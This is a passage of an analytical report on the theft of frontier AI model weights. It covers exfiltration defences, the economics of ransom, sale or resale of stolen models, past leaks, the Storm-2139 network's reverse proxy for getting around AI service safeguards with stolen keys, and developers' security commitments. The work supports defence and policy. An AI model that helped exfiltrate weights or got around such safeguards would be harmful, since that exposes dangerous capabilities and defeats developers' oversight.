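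Defence is difficult because stolen weights would leave through the same connections as customers' answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that defenders benefit from the large size of the weights and from the predictability of a language model's normal output, which is mostly text. The paper also explains that attackers benefit because customers expect to make an enormous number of requests every day, so a busy service has to send out a lot of data.

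Text compresses much better than weights do, so a developer could compress the model's answers and set a tighter limit on outgoing data without cutting customers off. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests keeping the most capable model behind a weaker one. The weaker model would write the full reply and send short questions to the stronger model, which could send back only a few bits at a time. Customers would lose some of the stronger model's ability in exchange for extra security. Neither measure would stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage device.

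Developers can also restrict who may open the file. RAND notes that most work with a model does not require free access to its weights, so staff can use the model through software that does not let them copy the weights. Anthropic (2026) described plans, first published in 2024, to give staff only temporary access to weights, after approval by more than one person and a check with a hardware key. It also planned to use fake weights as decoys, because anyone who opens them is probably an intruder.

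With such controls, one infected laptop or one employee deceived by phone should not be enough to reach the weights. That matters because most of the groups in the cases above got in through a single person or credential. The controls still have to guard against many kinds of attack. RAND's experts identified 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's report.

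### Ways to make money from a stolen model

A stolen model loses value quickly. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by August it was reporting on the risks of a successor, Mythos 5. The thief also has to compete with open-weight models, which anyone can download for free. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's post about Anthropic's latest risk assessment, rates one of these, GLM 5.3, as capable as Mythos 5, though this is one blogger's opinion. Even if open models are some months behind, a stolen model keeps its advantage only until they catch up.

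**Ransom.** A thief could demand that the developer pay to keep the weights private. The thief would need a terabyte of storage but no expensive processors, because a piece of the file would prove the theft without the thief having to run the model. The developer might pay a great deal to prevent misuse of the model as well as lost sales. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that a release of weights may let people remove a model's safeguards, which would give criminals and others full use of its most dangerous abilities.

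The developer would also have strong reasons to refuse to pay. As in any data theft, it could not check that the thief had deleted every copy. The threat also weakens as the developer releases better models and as open ones improve. Paying secretly might be hard too, since Anthropic (2026) has proposed a law under which the theft of a covered model's weights would itself count as a critical safety incident. Because the loss could be a matter of national security, the thief would probably attract more police attention than an ordinary ransomware gang.

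**Sale to a rival or a state.** A rival developer would already have the hardware to run the model. A rival in the United States or Europe would risk prosecution and lawsuits, and would have to hide the model's origin from its own engineers. A company beyond the reach of American courts has less to fear, but it may find distillation easier, which means training its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of distilling Claude through large networks of accounts, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026).

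Distillation may also be getting easier. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported that researchers at the security company Xint had found a flaw in how OpenAI's software condenses long conversations. The flaw let them move reasoning from one model to another, which could help a rival train on it. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects about 10,000 transcripts or more and really improves the copying model. Distillation passes on only some of a model's abilities, whereas the weights contain all of them, but a rival can distill a model without dealing with criminals.

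A state would have more use for the weights. It could run the model in secret and would not fear a lawsuit. The intelligence services most interested in a frontier model can also try to steal it themselves, though buying it would save them time and let them deny involvement. American law allows up to 10 years in prison for stealing trade secrets and up to 15 if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. Nobody outside such a deal knows what a state would pay. FulcrumSec claimed that a Chinese laboratory might have paid "a few million dollars" for much smaller models, but nobody has confirmed this.

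**A paid service.** The thief could also run the model and charge for things that legal services refuse to produce, such as malware or sexual images of real people. The whole model has to fit in the processors' memory. Eight of Nvidia's H200 processors have about 1.1 terabytes between them, and the model would leave little of that for customers' requests, so the service would probably need 16. At an illustrative rent of $3 an hour each, 16 processors would cost about $35,000 a month.

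A service running on stolen weights would have to advertise, take payments and rent servers for as long as it operated, and each of these could lead the police to its operators. It could not update the model, so customers would leave as better models appeared. A competitor could remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and offer a similar service without stealing anything.

A gang that used a stolen model in its own crimes would not need a buyer. It could use the model to find software flaws, write phishing messages or search stolen files, and the developer could not see what the gang was doing or cut off its access. This would add little to the legal risk its members already face. The gang would still need enough processors to hold the model, even if only a few people used it, and the theft would be worthwhile only if the model were better than those the gang could get free or use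 through a stolen account.

Criminals already do a lot with ordinary access to AI models. Anthropic (2026) described misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which it offers as services, between December 2025 and August 2026. It argues that AI mainly helps attackers work faster and against more targets, with fewer resources. A gang doesn't need the best model for that. Anthropic can see only misuse of its own models, so its cases cannot show how many criminals prefer open ones.

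### An illustrative calculation

The expected return on an attempted theft is the chance of getting the weights times the chance that somebody pays times the payment, minus the cost of the attempt. The numbers below are illustrative, though some are based on real cases. The $1 million cost is RAND's ceiling for an operation by a criminal syndicate. The 15% chance of payment is Coveware's rate for attacks that only steal data. The $50 million ransom is between FulcrumSec's $25 million demand and the record $75 million that Dark Angels received.

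| Scenario | Chance of theft | Chance of payment | Payment | Cost | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransom after a planned operation | 5% | 15% | $50 million | $1 million | −$625,000 |
| Same, with weaker security | 20% | 15% | $50 million | $1 million | +$500,000 |
| Same as the first, with a more frightened developer | 5% | 50% | $50 million | $1 million | +$250,000 |
| Ransom after a chance find | 1% | 15% | $50 million | $10,000 | +$65,000 |
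| Sale to a criminal or a company | 5% | 20% | $5 million | $1 million | −$950,000 |
| Sale to a state | 5% | 30% | $100 million | $1 million | +$500,000 |
| Paid service for six months | 5% | 100% | $210,000 | $1 million | −$989,500 |

The figure for the paid service assumes 3,500 customers who each pay $20 a month, or $70,000 a month in total. Half is spent on processors, which leaves about $35,000 a month. Even a thief certain to get the weights would not recover the $1 million within six months.

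Whether stealing weights for ransom is profitable depends mostly on the cost of each successful theft. For a thief who already has the weights, a 15% chance of a $50 million ransom is worth $7.5 million on average. A planned operation that costs $1 million per attempt and has a 5% chance of success costs an average of $20 million per success, so it loses money. If weaker security raises the chance to 20%, the average cost falls to $5 million and the operation is profitable.

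The chance find is more worrying because it starts from access the attacker already has. A group like TeamPCP, with hundreds of thousands of stolen credentials, might spend only $10,000 checking whether any of them leads to a model's weights. The search would be worth doing at a 1% chance of success, but at 0.1% the group would lose $2,500 on average. Limits on outgoing data and approval by two people could easily lower the chance that much, because one stolen credential would no longer be enough.

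A thief would also rarely be paid, which the averages don't show. In the first scenario, the chance is 0.75% per attempt, or about one payment in 133 attempts. There are far fewer than 133 frontier developers to attack, and few gangs could afford to lose $1 million repeatedly. An ordinary ransomware affiliate can spread the risk over many cheap break-ins. The table leaves out the risk of prison, which would make every option worse. It also leaves out the possibility that a thief could collect a ransom for a model and then sell it anyway, which would make ransom more attractive.

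The figures for a sale to a state are the least certain, since both the price and the chance of finding a buyer are guesses. If the chance of payment were 10% instead of 30%, the expected profit of $500,000 would become an expected loss of $500,000.

### NovelAI and LLaMA

The closest precedent for a criminal theft of frontier model weights is the much smaller case of NovelAI, a subscription service that generates stories and images. In October 2022, intruders got into its code repositories, and its source code and image models soon spread through file-sharing networks. There is no public record of a ransom demand or a sale.

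NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, tried to have the leaked files taken down. A Japanese post on Hugging Face, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, reproduces a copyright complaint that Anlatan sent to Google on 12 November 2022, about five weeks after the leak. The complaint concerned an online notebook that people were using to distribute the model files. The post also raises the suspicion that Anything V3, a popular free image model, infringed copyright. Takedown notices can remove links, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

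NovelAI's leaked image models were only a few gigabytes each and ran on an ordinary gaming graphics card, so thousands of people could use them at home. They were based on Stable Diffusion, a free model, so many hobbyists already had the software to run them. Far fewer people would have the hardware to run a leaked frontier model at first, but a company could rent that hardware and offer the model to everyone else.

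Meta's LLaMA language model leaked in 2023 without a break-in. Meta began giving the weights to researchers who applied for them in February, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them publicly. The largest version had 65 billion parameters at two bytes each, or about 130 gigabytes. Meta sent takedown notices. In July it released a successor, Llama 2, free for most commercial uses. Anyone who bought the leaked weights in March would have had about four months before a better model was available for free.

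In its 2024 report, RAND identified at least one leading model that had leaked irretrievably, and perhaps a second. It cites LLaMA and a Mistral model that leaked in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked the Mistral model. Both leaks came from someone who had received the weights legitimately, and there is no sign that anyone tried to make money from them. A developer that sends weights to customers or partners has to protect those copies as well as its own.

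More recent thefts from AI companies have mostly involved code and personal data. Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code* describes a break-in at the AI music company Suno, in which a hacker took source code and reportedly the details of hundreds of thousands of customers. Suno found the intrusion in November 2025 and said that the code was mostly out of date and that no sensitive personal information was compromised. Separately, Anthropic published about 500,000 lines of code from its programming tool, Claude Code, through a packaging error. Neither incident is reported to have exposed weights.

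### The trade in stolen access

Criminals have found it easier to make money from access to models that other companies run. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to produce illicit content with its Azure OpenAI Service, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The thieves, a network Microsoft calls Storm-2139, had collected the keys from public websites where customers had exposed them.

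Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network's members into three groups. Creators wrote tools for getting around the safeguards of generative AI services. Providers adapted these tools and supplied them to users, often with different levels of service at different prices. Users generated content with them, much of it sexual images of celebrities.

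The tools included a reverse proxy, a program that sits between the user and the real service. It adds a stolen key to the user's request and passes the request on, so the service treats it as coming from a paying customer. The service then answers the request and bills the key's owner. In its complaint, Microsoft said that one defendant's version of the proxy worked with Google's cloud and used what appeared to be stolen Google keys.

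In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia, and the court let it seize a website important to their operation. Members of the network responded by publishing personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and some emailed the lawyers to blame other members. In one email, an anonymous sender described a proxy with more than 3,500 users and a scheme that might have stolen millions of dollars' worth of service, but an anonymous accusation is weak evidence of the network's size.

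In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who it said lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations. Microsoft says the lawsuit disrupted the network and deterred its members. The quarrels among members are evidence that it disrupted the network, but weaker evidence that it deterred them, since others can still find exposed keys and use similar software.

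Economics explains why criminals trade in stolen keys but apparently not in stolen weights. If the 3,500 customers in the calculation above used stolen keys, the seller would keep almost all of the $70,000 a month, because the keys' owners would pay for the processors. The seller would not need a costly break-in and could move customers to each new model as soon as it came out. But the owner can cancel a stolen key, and the developer can monitor requests and refuse some of them. Weights would be worth the extra trouble mainly to someone who needed secrecy, permanent use or a model with no safeguards.

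Using a restricted model without permission can be easier than stealing its weights. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to about 40 companies so that they could strengthen their security before a wider release. Landymore, citing Bloomberg, reported in Futurism that a small group of Discord users gained access on the day of the announcement. Fortune (2026) added that they kept using it, though not for cyberattacks. It also quoted a security executive who thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at those companies probably had access.

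Anthropic later disclosed that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. This was probably the same incident. Anthropic stopped the access within 90 minutes of an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took any weights, but the people involved could use one of the most restricted models in the world without having to copy it or run it themselves.

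### Would a group try anyway?

One reason to doubt that criminals will steal frontier weights is that extortion groups depend on quick, repeatable attacks, while stealing well-protected weights might take months of work on one target. The $25,000 price for Mistral's internal code also suggests that there are few buyers. Criminals can already do most of what they want with open-weight models or stolen accounts.

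The case that criminals would steal model weights rests on motives that the calculation leaves out or understates. Lapsus$ published Samsung's source code without any known demand, and a group like that would not need a buyer for a model. Publishing a famous model's weights would bring the group more attention than any of its earlier leaks. A state might pay far more than criminal buyers would, or hire a gang to steal the weights. A developer that believed its model could help people make weapons might be far more willing to pay extortionists than the companies in Coveware's figures, most of which were protecting business records.

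The two sides disagree partly about what the groups can do. A group that wants fame doesn't need to sell the weights, but it still has to get past a limit on outgoing data or a requirement for a second person's approval. Lapsus$ succeeded with simple methods against companies where one account gave access to a great deal. If the same methods could reach a frontier model's weights, the lack of a market would offer little protection. Otherwise, only a patient and well-funded group could steal them, and such groups have the most reason to care about the expected return.

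In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company says it expects the threat to grow for three reasons. It is adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to target. AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than companies can strengthen their defences. And as developers check their customers more carefully and make distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. The last reason applies most to rivals and states, since criminals who lose their accounts can turn to open models.

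Planning a theft for ransom therefore looks like a poor investment for most gangs, if developers' controls work as described. An opportunistic theft is more plausible, especially from a smaller developer or a partner that holds a copy of the weights. A group that got a model this way might try to sell it, find no buyer it trusted, and publish it to build its reputation, as FulcrumSec did with Novo Nordisk's models.

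### What developers promise

Anthropic makes the most specific public commitment on criminal groups. It first applied its current protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic lists protecting weights from theft as one of their aims. The protections cover cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with chains of previously unknown software flaws, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can yet withstand those states.

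The exclusion of insiders matters because extortion groups recruit them. Until May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. That month, Anthropic first applied the standard and also widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. The standard would apparently still cover an ordinary employee who accepted a bribe, but the line between ordinary and sophisticated insiders is vague.

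Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. It also recommends that all frontier developers guard against opportunistic theft of weights, for example through central control of outside applications and software updates. TeamPCP's poisoned packages show why that advice is sensible. For models with more dangerous abilities, the policy recommends security close to RAND's fourth level, which is meant to withstand most state operations. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

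The August risk report lists ten security controls, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access to weights, hardware keys, and a rule that computers run only approved software. Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten and did not say which six. Withholding them may keep useful information from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the controls have serious gaps.

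In version 3.1 of its framework, published on 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind recommends what it calls Security Level 2+ for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. This level builds on RAND's second level, which is meant to stop professional but opportunistic attackers, by adding measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. The added measures "may include" background checks, dedicated teams for insider threats and practice attacks that imitate a capable adversary. Google DeepMind recommends RAND's third level, which is designed to stop criminal syndicates, only for models that substantially speed up AI research.

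Its reasoning for the lower level is that the people who would gain the most help with weapons from a stolen model are unlikely to be able to steal it. This is open to question, because the thief and the user need not be the same person. A capable gang could publish the weights, and then anyone with enough hardware could use them. The framework does acknowledge that a leak could be highly damaging. It also allows the company to accept weaker security than recommended if, for example, that security at least matches what others apply to similar models.

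OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists security measures but doesn't name the attackers they should withstand. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, requires several people to approve access and keeps detailed logs. It runs models in isolated environments with outgoing connections restricted by default. These are sensible defences against a criminal group, but the framework sets no standard that outsiders could use to judge whether they had failed.

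OpenAI has since tightened some controls for its Astra model. It said it would recommend security measures to outside partners that run its riskier tests, which addresses the kind of weakness that exposed Mythos Preview. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that the company had paused its largest planned run of one type of training while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI was also preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework, a separate policy on severe risks.

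Outside assessments are limited. RAND wrote in July 2026 that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures it recommends at its lower security levels, which is a cautious guess about the industry, not an inspection of any company. A review of Google DeepMind's policy, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the higher security level but said the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability. OpenAI says that outside assessors test its security, and Anthropic's plans include outside teams that simulate attacks. Neither has published results showing whether a team with a criminal syndicate's budget could reach its weights.
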